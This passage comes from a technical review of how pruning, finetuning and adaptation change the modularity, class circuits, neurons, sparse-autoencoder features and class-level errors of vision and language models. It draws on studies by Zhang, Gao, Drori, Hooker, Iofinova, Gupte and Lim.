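### More modular weights

To measure modularity, Zhang treats each MLP as a graph whose nodes are its inputs, hidden units and outputs, and whose edges are weighted by the absolute values of the MLP's weights. An algorithm splits the nodes into 12 groups, keeping strong connections within groups as far as possible. The *cut* is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's edge weight that leads out of the group. Sparse graphs are easier to split even if their connections are random, so Zhang compares each graph with shuffled copies that have the same number of zeros. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real graph.

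The gap between the model and its shuffled copies doubles at 70% sparsity and nearly quadruples at 90%, while finetuning alone leaves it at 0.27. This gap is summed over 12 groups, so the average difference per group is much smaller. The share of edge weight that stays inside a group is higher than in the shuffled copies by about 2 percentage points in the dense model and 9 points at 90% sparsity, which still leaves the groups far from being separate modules.

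Most of the increase comes from the positions of the zeros. When only the surviving weights are shuffled and the zeros stay in place, the gap at 70% sparsity is 0.33 instead of 0.54. The gap is also 0.33 when Wanda removes only 10% of the weights. In the pruned models, about 40% of the groups each contain less than 1% of an MLP's nodes, compared with 20% in the dense model. Every group counts equally in the cut, so small clusters that split off may add to the gap without making the rest of the network easier to read.

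### How to extract a circuit for one class

Modular weights would be useful if they led to simpler decisions. To test this, Zhang looks for class circuits, which are made of nodes. A node is either a single number, such as the activation of a hidden unit in an MLP, or the complete output of an attention head's query, key or value. The model computes nodes at eight places in each layer, and DeiT-III has 74,160 in total. To test whether a set of nodes is a circuit for alligators, Zhang freezes every other node at its average activation and checks whether the model still makes the same decision about alligators.

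There are far too many sets to try them all, so an optimisation procedure learns a number $m_i$ for each node and keeps the node if $m_i$ is positive. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x), y(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sigma(m_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on a two-way decision. $z^m(x)$ contains the reduced model's score for the class and its highest score for any other class, and $y(x)$ is 1 if the full model predicts the class and 0 otherwise. The second term is a smooth count of the nodes kept, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\lambda$ is the penalty per node.

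The target $y$ comes from the full model, not from the correct labels. A circuit trained on labels can do better by correcting the model's mistakes, but then it no longer explains the model. For one heavily pruned model, circuits trained on labels separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the full model.

A second safeguard concerns LayerNorm, which rescales each vector in a transformer to a standard spread. Freezing most nodes makes the activations vary less, so LayerNorm amplifies the variation that remains, and a few nodes can then appear to have the effect of many. Zhang prevents this by making every LayerNorm divide by at least the number it would use in the full model.

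The circuits must also be equally faithful before one compares their sizes, because it is easy to make a circuit smaller by letting it copy its model less accurately. The same $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee equal fidelity. Nor does equal agreement with the full model. Suppose a heavily pruned model assigns only 10 of 100 images to a class. A circuit that never predicts the class agrees with it on 90 images without having captured anything. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

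$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the circuit and the model each predict the class. In the example both are 0.9, so $\kappa$ is 0. A perfect copy has a $\kappa$ of 1.

For each class, the target is the lowest $\kappa$ among the models' circuits, and the procedure trims the others to the smallest size that still reaches it. For alligators, the dense model's circuit had a $\kappa$ of 0.72 with 16.7% of the nodes, but the least faithful of the other models' circuits reached only 0.68. Trimmed to that level, the dense circuit had 15.8% of the nodes. The average target over 100 classes was 0.69.

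### Circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes

The dense model's class circuits contain 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100 nodes. In the four models pruned with Wanda, the average circuit is larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or 420 to 620 nodes, and all four 95% intervals for the increase are above zero. The increase is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if pruning simplified decisions. About a third of the classes did get smaller circuits.

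Part of the increase comes from finetuning. In a separate comparison, the finetuned dense model's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and those of the model pruned to 70% were another 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits most, by 2.12 points.

When counted in weights instead of nodes, the pruned circuits shrink roughly in proportion to the whole model. They have about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, while the model has 3.3 and 10 times fewer. One would expect these reductions if nothing about the circuits had changed. The circuits' share of the surviving weights rises slightly, from 22.8% to between 24 and 25%.

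Pruning also did not separate the circuits for different classes. Zhang defines the shared core as the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. In the dense model, this core is 17.7% as large as an average circuit. The figure hardly changed at 70% sparsity and rose to 19.7% at 90% sparsity.

The extra nodes may partly be an artefact of the test, because a model that loses more accuracy when nodes are frozen might need a larger circuit for that reason alone. After freezing a random 10% of the nodes at their averages, the dense model keeps 76% of its accuracy, the models pruned to 70% keep about half, and those pruned to 90% keep almost none. To check whether this affected the results, Zhang replaced nodes with their activations on other images instead of with averages. For 20 classes, the circuits of a model pruned to 70% were still larger than the dense model's, but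 at 90% the difference disappeared. So it is uncertain whether heavy pruning enlarges circuits, but there is no sign that it shrinks them.

Other details of the procedure affect the measured circuit sizes. When the training images were sorted by class, the circuits of one model pruned to 90% were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, but only 1.5 points larger when the same images were shuffled. Without the limit on LayerNorm, some pruned circuits looked smaller than the dense ones, though the difference was not statistically clear. The absolute sizes are also inflated. A dense circuit trained with a higher penalty per node was as faithful as a trimmed one and had 7.3 points fewer nodes. The inflation was about equal for dense and pruned models, so the comparison between them still holds. But even the smaller circuits have thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to read from beginning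 to end.

The circuits' small size matters little unless the model uses them to recognise classes. Zhang tests this by restoring deleted weights, and the results indicate that the dense circuits contain much of what each class depends on.

### How the control changes the other results

For neurons, Zhang selects the 50 last-layer MLP units that most affect a class's score. Discriminability measures how well a unit's activation separates images of that class from other images, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Label entropy measures how many classes the unit responds to.

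Compared with finetuning without pruning, which is the proper control, pruning to 70% sparsity makes neurons slightly more discriminative (0.791 versus 0.773). Both scores are below the original dense model's 0.853. Finetuning alone accounts for the whole increase in label entropy at 70% sparsity, from 3.23 to 3.40. A unit would have those entropies if it responded equally to about 25 and 30 classes, respectively. At 90% sparsity, the equivalent number rises to about 45 classes, which finetuning doesn't explain.

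Pruning does not always produce this small benefit for neurons. In DeiT-B, it made them less discriminative than in the finetuned control. In DeiT-III with distillation, where the original model is the control, discriminability fell from 0.853 to 0.818. Pruning's effect on single neurons evidently depends on the model and on the method used to restore its accuracy.

Zhang also trained a BatchTopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the class token of each model and applied the same two measures to the 50 latents most active for each class. Pruning lowered discriminability in both DeiT models, including relative to the finetuned control. In DeiT-III, it fell from 0.673 to 0.661. Some of the drop may come from the SAEs, because the pruned model's SAE explained 94.1% of the variance, while the finetuned control's explained 96.1%. Between 68 and 86% of the latents were never active, so the SAEs weren't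 especially good.

Attribution maps mark the pixels that supposedly drive a prediction. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records the model's confidence as they disappear. Confidence drops early if the map is good, so a lower average is better. By this test, pruning seems to improve the maps a great deal, because average confidence falls from 0.216 in the dense model to 0.180 at 70% sparsity and 0.084 at 90%.

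But the average also falls when pixels are deleted in random order, from 0.394 to 0.317 and 0.093, because the pruned models lose confidence whichever pixels are missing. The map's advantage, which is the random average minus the map's average, shrinks from 0.18 to 0.14 and 0.01. When a model loses confidence at any deletion, even a good map has almost no room to do better than a random order, so the deletion test isn't informative about the 90% model's maps. In the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, the same maps beat a random order by 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the dense model.

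Across these measures of neurons, SAE features and attribution maps, finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons. A gentler finetune, which lowered the dense model's accuracy by less than a point, still had at least as large an effect as pruning on four of six measures. Anyone who compares a pruned and finetuned model with the original is therefore likely to attribute changes to pruning that it didn't cause.

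Zhang found no clear correlation between changes in circuit size and changes in any other measure; the strongest correlation was 0.15. If pruning simplified how a model recognises some classes, the circuits, neurons and attribution maps for those classes would probably change together.

The study covers two closely related supervised models and removes only individual weights. The results might differ for DINOv2 or CLIP, or for a model that loses whole attention heads. The study's intervals reflect variation between classes but not between repeated training runs.

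### Language models that are sparse from the start

In language models, making weights sparse during training does seem to lead to simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, so the model can keep changing which connections it uses.

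They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as a dense model's. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects a quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

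One of these circuits counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model counts this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

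However, Gao and colleagues estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. Studying one also explains a new model rather than an existing one. In a first attempt to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a fixed dense model at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

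### Can a small circuit be wrong?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on simple English sentences. The sparse models had smaller circuits in two of three tasks, but only some did in the third. This supports the original result in one important respect, because Drori counted nodes. Counting edges, as Gao and colleagues did, can favour a sparse model just because it has fewer weights, as happened with the pruned vision transformers.

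But the circuits often didn't match what the full model does. Drori ran the search on a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The model had never learned to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right over 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The search can evidently build a new mechanism by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

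Other circuits solved real tasks in the wrong way. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender also works. Many of the circuits used this rule, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been using that rule. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

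Drori blames the circuit-finding method rather than the sparse training. The experiments also froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which gives smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, possibly less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which would allow every supposedly irrelevant node to be replaced with any value it normally takes. The bracket example is stronger evidence than circuit size because it predicted a mistake that the full model then made.

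The objection applies to vision too. Zhang found that circuits trained on labels could learn to assign images of one class to an unrelated class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the dense model's nodes. Training circuits to match the model's own decisions avoids rewarding such a rule, and the limit on LayerNorm closes one loophole. But the search could still find a way to reach the same decisions that differs from the model's, so a class circuit's size isn't a reliable measure of the model without further tests such as restoration.

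### Training around sparsity

Zhang suggests that the results in vision and language differ because of when the models became sparse. A model that is sparse during training can organise its computation around the few connections it has. Pruning removes weights after the model has learned to compute with many connections, and two epochs of finetuning with the zeros fixed leave little opportunity to reorganise that computation. Wanda and magnitude pruning also don't take into account which class a weight serves, so they don't favour separate circuits for separate classes.

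Zhang cites some other evidence for this idea from Golechha and colleagues, who trained image networks to have modular weights. These networks developed smaller class circuits, although their modules were no more specialised in particular classes. But training from scratch may not be the only way to get smaller circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of existing language models as products of sparse matrices and, according to Zhang, found smaller circuits at equal fidelity. This method introduces new units between the old ones, whereas pruning is limited to the units that dense training produced. The choice of units may therefore matter as much as how the network was trained.

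Frankle and Bau's results count somewhat against the explanation. They retrained their pruned networks from an early stage with most weights missing, which gave the networks plenty of opportunity to reorganise, and the number of concept units still didn't rise. However, they used dense training to choose which weights to keep, and they counted units rather than circuits.

The two main studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. The sparsest language models kept one weight in 1,000, while the sparsest vision transformers kept one in ten. The language models also had sparse activations, with at most a quarter of the nodes active at each place. They chose between two continuations of simple code, while a class circuit in a vision model has to tell one kind of object from 999 others. Any of these differences could explain why the circuits had a dozen nodes in the language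 models and thousands in the vision models.

Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. To isolate the effect of sparse training, researchers could compare this model at 70% and 90% sparsity with a pruned model of equal sparsity and a dense model of equal accuracy, counting circuit nodes at equal fidelity. Another model could start from weights saved early in training, with the weights that Wanda removed fixed at zero, as in Frankle and Bau's procedure. If only the model whose connections were selected during training had smaller circuits, that would strongly support the explanation. If the model with Wanda's zeros also had smaller circuits, longer retraining would be enough, and pruning could still be useful. If neither did, the small circuits in language models would more likely come from extreme sparsity, sparse activations or easy tasks.

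## What does compression damage, and does an explanation of the dense model still hold?

When pruning lowers a network's accuracy by one point, the loss may be spread across all classes or concentrated in a few. If it is concentrated, an explanation of the dense model could still fit the pruned one on most images but be wrong on the rest.

### What a small drop in accuracy can hide

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of compression to separate its effects from random variation between training runs. Most of their results come from ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and also tested quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits.

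To find which classes compression affects, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, then tested whether this difference changed between the dense and compressed networks. A class counts as affected if the change is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05).

For each image, they also compared the most common prediction among the 30 dense networks with the most common prediction among the 30 compressed ones, and flagged the image if the two differed. For example, they would flag an image if 18 dense networks predicted "canoe" and 12 predicted "paddle", while 13 compressed networks predicted "canoe" and 17 predicted "paddle". The comparison doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it needs no labels and one can also run it on new images.

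| Compression | Accuracy, % | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Flagged images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

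Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 170 classes moved significantly away from the average. Some did better relative to the average and others did worse. The typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, so the harm was concentrated in certain classes.

The smallest numbers in the table are probably noise. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would count as affected even if compression changed nothing, which is close to the 58 for 16-bit weights and the 68 for light pruning. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet the comparison still flagged 2,019 images. Comparing any two sets of 30 networks would probably flag around that many, because the networks split almost evenly on some images. Subtracting those from the count at 90% sparsity leaves about 3,000 images, or 6% of the test set, whose usual answer changed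 because of pruning. Comparing two sets of dense networks would give the exact baseline.

Quantisation seems to do less uneven harm than pruning at similar memory savings, but not at equal accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm, since fixed-point weights affected 119 classes and 90% pruning affected 637. But the heavily pruned networks had lost 4.1 points of accuracy, compared with 0.2 for the quantised ones. Light pruning reached the same accuracy as fixed-point weights and affected fewer classes. Eight-bit weights save 75% of the memory used by the original 32-bit weights. For similar savings, at best slightly smaller, removing 70% of the weights affected 372 classes.

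### Hard images and doubtful labels

Even the dense networks did badly on the flagged images. Their accuracy was 39.8% on a sample of the images flagged at 90% sparsity and 81.2% on a sample of the others. This is partly a result of the method, which selects images on which networks disagree, because at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

To find out what the flagged images have in common, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images without knowing which ones the method had flagged:

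| Property | Flagged images, % | Other images, % |
|---|---|---|
| Requires telling apart very similar classes | 43.6 | 8.9 |
| Shows several objects that could supply the label | 59.2 | 39.5 |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Shows the object as a drawing, sculpture or the like | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Is blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The clearest difference is in fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. A pruned network that confuses the two has lost knowledge. But when a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one answer to the other is hardly damage. The count of flagged images therefore overstates how much knowledge the network lost, though it correctly shows that the network's behaviour changed.

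Corrupted images were no more common among the flagged ones, but adding corruption reduced the pruned networks' accuracy more than the dense networks'. At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks' accuracy on ordinary test images was 5% lower, in relative terms, than the dense networks'. It was 8% lower on images with altered brightness and 40% lower on images with artificial shot noise. Testing only on clean photographs can therefore miss most of the difference between a dense network and its pruned version.

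### When pruning strengthens a bias

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, studied which social biases pruning strengthens. They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, to predict 40 attributes of people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and removed between 80% and 99.5% of its weights. Their main measure, bias amplification, compares the network's predictions with the true labels. For example, if men make up 80% of the people labelled as having a double chin but 85% of those predicted to have one, the bias amplification for this attribute and gender is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. The dense network's actual value was 0.053.

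Removing 99.5% of the network's weights increased bias amplification even though accuracy was slightly higher, at 91.1% compared with 90.4% for the dense network. Bias amplification changed little up to 90% sparsity, grew slightly between 90 and 95%, and rose more clearly beyond that. The share of uncertain predictions, those between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly doubled from the dense network to the sparsest one. The sparse networks also predicted the rarer value of each attribute less often.

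Iofinova and colleagues also tested how well the network's output for each attribute could be predicted from its outputs for the other 39. The average R² rose from 0.31 in the dense network to 0.36 at 99.5% sparsity. They think the sparse network has a more compact representation in which the attributes are more entangled. That is plausible, but outputs can also become more correlated because the last layer combines unchanged features differently. Linear probes for each attribute on both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

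These networks tolerated pruning much better than those of Hooker and colleagues, who saw clear damage at 90% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues think this is probably because they ranked weights across the whole network, instead of removing the same share from every layer, and trained for longer. So the damage doesn't depend only on the share of weights removed. The training task also affects bias. Before pruning, a network trained to predict only "oval face" had a bias amplification of about 0.15 for gender, compared with 0.04 for the same attribute in the network trained on all 40 attributes. Pruning hardly changed the higher figure.

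The dense network's behavior helps predict what will go wrong. Its bias amplification explained 73% of the variation between attributes at the highest sparsity levels. The dense network was also far more likely to be uncertain about the images whose usual answer changed. Iofinova and colleagues used this uncertainty to reduce the bias. When they replaced the pruned network's answers with correct labels for the 5% of images on which the dense network was least certain, average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity fell by 23%, and it fell by 35% when they did this for 10% of images. Using the dense network's answers instead of human labels also helped substantially.

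Some CelebA labels make these biases hard to interpret. For example, the cropped photographs often don't show whether someone is wearing a necktie, so a network has to guess from other cues, including gender. Pruning also need not increase bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for unbiased subnetworks inside ordinarily trained models.

### Changes that finetuning makes without pruning

Zhang's finetuned dense control shows that at moderate sparsity, much of the apparent damage to a pruned vision transformer comes from finetuning. The finetuned dense model gave the same answer as the original on 90.0% of images. A model pruned to 70% and finetuned the same way agreed with the original on 87.8%, so pruning lowered agreement by about two points beyond the ten lost to finetuning.

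The same holds for individual classes. The changes in their accuracies had a standard deviation of 5.3 points from finetuning alone and 5.7 from pruning to 70% sparsity on top of that. With only 50 test images per class, many of these changes are noise. When Zhang split each class's images in half, the losses in the two halves had a correlation-based reliability of 0.49 at 70% sparsity and 0.70 at 90%, so the heavy losses at 90% are mostly real. Wanda and magnitude pruning also caused those losses in largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

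When a compressed model replaces a dense one, all the changes matter, whatever their cause, so distillation seems to be a safer way to recover accuracy than finetuning on labels. The distilled model with 70% of its weights removed agreed with the original on 90.7% of images, and the KL divergence between their outputs was 0.15, compared with 0.72 after finetuning on labels. An explanation of the original is more likely to hold for a model that matches its outputs more closely, though similar outputs don't prove that the computation is the same.

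### Putting the deleted weights back

To find out where the damage to a class comes from, Zhang prunes the dense model and then restores some of the deleted weights. If the class circuit extracted from the dense model contains what the class depends on, restoring the weights inside it should repair the class. The test goes as follows:

1. Remove 70% of the weights of DeiT-III in one step, with Wanda or magnitude pruning, and do not retrain.
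2. Choose a class and take its circuit from the dense model. A weight lies inside the circuit if it connects two of the circuit's nodes.
3. Return a sample of the deleted weights inside the circuit to their original values. Everything else stays pruned.
4. Measure how much of the class's lost log-probability comes back.
5. Start again from the pruned model and restore equally many weights elsewhere, as a control.

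Let $\ell_c$ be the average log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer on images of class $c$. The share of damage undone over all 100 classes is

$$\frac{\sum_c \big(\ell_c^{\text{restored}} - \ell_c^{\text{pruned}}\big)}{\sum_c \big(\ell_c^{\text{dense}} - \ell_c^{\text{pruned}}\big)}.$$

If pruning lowers $\ell_c$ from −0.3 to −1.3 and restoration raises it to −0.4, restoration has recovered 0.9 of the 1.0 lost, or 90%. Because the sums come before the division, badly damaged classes count for more.

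Restoring weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% from magnitude pruning. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the model's layers. In the Wanda-pruned model, restoring them raised average accuracy on the classes from 70% to 84%.

Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits undid at most 42% of the damage, and restoring them in random sets of nodes undid at most 22%. Other classes' circuits probably did better than random sets because class circuits share some nodes. To test whether the class's own circuit simply contains weights that are more important in general, Zhang also restored weights outside the circuit from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. When both groups had the same number of weights in every layer and score range, restoring weights in the class's own circuit undid 94% of the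 damage from Wanda, while restoring the control weights undid 8%. Restoring weights in the class's own circuit undid more damage than the control for all 100 classes.

The American alligator class lost the most log-probability. Pruning with Wanda reduced the model's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92% but undid only 79% of the loss in log-probability, so the model was less confident than before pruning. Restoring weights in other classes' circuits undid 28% of that loss.

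Another way to look for a class's important weights is to score each weight on images of the class, without extracting a circuit. Restoring the weights picked by the best of five such scores undid 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Scores based on the pruned model's gradients failed because restoring the weights they picked made the model predict the class for almost any image. The share of these false answers on other classes' images rose by 60 to 88 points. Zhang therefore counts a restoration as a repair only if it barely increases false answers and barely lowers accuracy on other classes. Restoring the class's own circuit met this standard and raised accuracy on other classes by 4 to 9 points.

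The test partly addresses the worry that a circuit search can build a mechanism the full model doesn't use. During restoration, the whole model runs, with no node held at its average. If the search had built an alligator circuit that the full model doesn't use, we would have no particular reason to expect that restoring the circuit's weights would help the full model recognise alligators. In the older transformer DeiT-B, restoring the classes' own circuits also undid 80% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while restoring other classes' circuits undid at most 37%.

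But the circuits are large, and the result doesn't show that every node in them matters. Two extractions for the same class had a node overlap of only 0.65 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), even with the training images in the same order. Several other sets of nodes would therefore probably pass the same test as the alligator circuit. Zhang also tested restoration only on models without retraining. After finetuning, the surviving weights have adapted to the missing ones, and the old values might no longer fit, so it is unknown whether the dense circuits also show where a pruned and finetuned model is still damaged.

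### Larger circuits, larger losses

Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tend to lose more accuracy when Zhang prunes it to 90% and finetunes it. The rank correlations are 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning in the main text, but 0.44 and 0.54 in an appendix table. Either way, the association is moderate, and circuit size leaves most of the differences in accuracy loss unexplained.

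The association does not seem to depend on pruning deleting a larger share of larger circuits. Wanda did delete a larger share of them, keeping between 13.4 and 19.0% of the weights in each circuit. But magnitude pruning kept between 10.4 and 11.3% in every circuit, and the association was at least as strong.

This doesn't prove that a large circuit makes a class fragile, because a class that is hard to tell from its neighbours might both need many nodes and be easy to damage. Circuit size correlates with the dense model's confidence and with the distance of the class's images from the decision boundary, each at about 0.7 in absolute value. After Zhang controlled for these and four other factors, the correlations between circuit size and fragility in five pruned models were still between 0.19 and 0.50, although the lowest was no longer statistically significant. They were also weaker when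 Zhang extracted the circuits from images sorted by class.

As a stricter test, Zhang fitted a model of accuracy loss to some classes and predicted the loss for the others. Adding circuit size to the known factors improved the predictions for magnitude pruning but did not clearly improve them for Wanda. At least with Wanda, then, extracting a hundred circuits does little to help predict which classes a pruned model will get wrong.

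### Reusing a dictionary on a pruned model

If an SAE's dictionary still fits after compression, researchers don't need to train a new one, and they can keep the labels they gave to its latents. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, after removing half their weights with Wanda. They compared an SAE trained on the original model, the same SAE with some of its own weights removed, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model. These are their results for the main activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

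| Measure on the pruned model | Original SAE | Original SAE, 25% of its weights removed | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Loss on text (3.125 without an SAE) | 3.234 | 3.219 | 3.297 |
| KL divergence from the output without an SAE | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.219 |

The new SAE explains slightly more variance, but the old one preserves the pruned model's behaviour better. This may be because the new SAE is less well trained, since the old one comes from Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs. The new SAE's advantage in explained variance is larger for the outputs of attention (0.859 to 0.802) and the MLP (0.750 to 0.631).

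Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE after pruning the model may be unnecessary. This is reasonable if the aim is to reconstruct activations, but it doesn't show that the latents still mean the same thing. They made all their comparisons on pruned models, so they don't show how much worse the old SAE fits than it did on the dense model. On GPT-2, they could also delete up to 90% of the SAE's weights with only a slight increase in reconstruction error for two of the three kinds of activation. An SAE that can lose that much and still reconstruct well would probably still score well if a few concepts had disappeared from the model.

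Zhang's SAEs don't show whether the result holds for vision models, because each SAE comes from the model it describes.

### One dictionary before and after adaptation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) reused a dictionary on a vision model that had been adapted to new tasks rather than compressed. They trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 latents, on CLIP's patches and class token. They then applied it to CLIP before and after MaPLe, an adaptation method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few trained vectors to the inputs of its image and text networks.

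For each class, they counted how many patches activate each latent and ranked the latents by this count. A latent counts as kept if it ranks high both before and after adaptation, as lost if it ranks high only before, and as gained if it ranks high only after. To count as lost or gained, it has to move between the top 50 and a rank below 100, so small shifts don't register. The table gives their normalised averages per class for five of the eleven tasks, using the classes on which MaPLe was trained:

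| Task | Kept | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 | 88.1 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| Aircraft models | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 | 75.2 |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

On flower images, adaptation raised accuracy by 32 points, while the top latents stayed almost the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. In a second experiment that supports this, they kept only the latents most typical of each class, and the adapted model classified images better than the original did with the same number of latents. The exception was satellite images, where more than a third of the top latents after adaptation were new.

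A model's accuracy can fall even when its list of concepts barely changes. Lim and colleagues also tested MaPLe on classes it had not been trained on. On unseen car models, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.6%, although 11.10 latents were kept and only 0.12 lost and 0.16 gained. A dictionary of the image network can show that CLIP still represents the same properties of a car, but the drop in accuracy may come from how the model matches those properties to class names.

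MaPLe is an easy case for reusing a dictionary because CLIP's weights stay frozen. Pruning changes most of the weights directly, and finetuning then changes the rest. The model may keep the same concepts but represent them with different directions, and PatchSAE's results don't show how well a reused dictionary would work after these changes.

### How to list lost and gained concepts

For concepts that have labels, one can train a linear probe for each concept on both models and compare the scores. A concept whose score drops sharply may have been lost. Each model gets its own probes, so they can still detect a concept whose direction has changed. Counting the units that match a labelled concept, as Frankle and Bau did, can overstate the loss, because a concept that no longer matches a single unit may still be readable from several others.

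Zhang ran probes of this kind with image classes as the concepts. Each probe used only the few MLP units that best separated a class from the others. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random image of the class above a random image of another class. With eight units in the early layers, the score was 0.884 for the finetuned dense model, 0.880 at 70% sparsity and 0.857 at 90%. In the late layers, it fell only from 0.963 to 0.948 at 90% sparsity, although accuracy was 20 points lower. So the pruned model still had most of the information about the classes but had become worse at using it. The comparison slightly favors the pruned model, because the probes distinguished a class from 99 others, while the model had to choose among 1,000.

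Probes can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled. A dictionary can, but one that comes from the dense model has a blind spot. Suppose that the dense model represents stripes along the first of three axes and beaks along the second, and doesn't use the third. Its dictionary has one latent for each of the two concepts. During compression and finetuning, the model loses "beak" and starts to use the third axis for photographers' watermarks, which happen to be common in pictures of birds. Now both models receive a photograph of a striped bird with a beak and a watermark:

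| | Activation | "Stripes" latent | "Beak" latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed model | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can tell from the dictionary that "stripes" remains and "beak" is gone. The dictionary has no latent for watermarks, so the new concept shows up only in the reconstruction error. We can tell from that error that something is missing, but we can't identify what it is.

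The activation would also be (1, 0, 1) if compression had moved "beak" from the second axis to the third. "Beak" would then appear lost in the dictionary even though the model still represented it, and a new probe for beaks would correct the error. If the watermark's direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), which overlaps with stripes, the "stripes" latent would be active at 0.6 on a plain bird with a watermark. Someone who trusted the old label would wrongly conclude that the bird had stripes.

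One remedy is to look at the images with the largest increase in error, or to train a second dictionary on what the first one leaves out. Another is to train one dictionary on both models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method in which several models share one sparse code $Z$, while each model $j$ has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$. In the simplest notation, the reconstruction for model $j$ is

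$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}.$$

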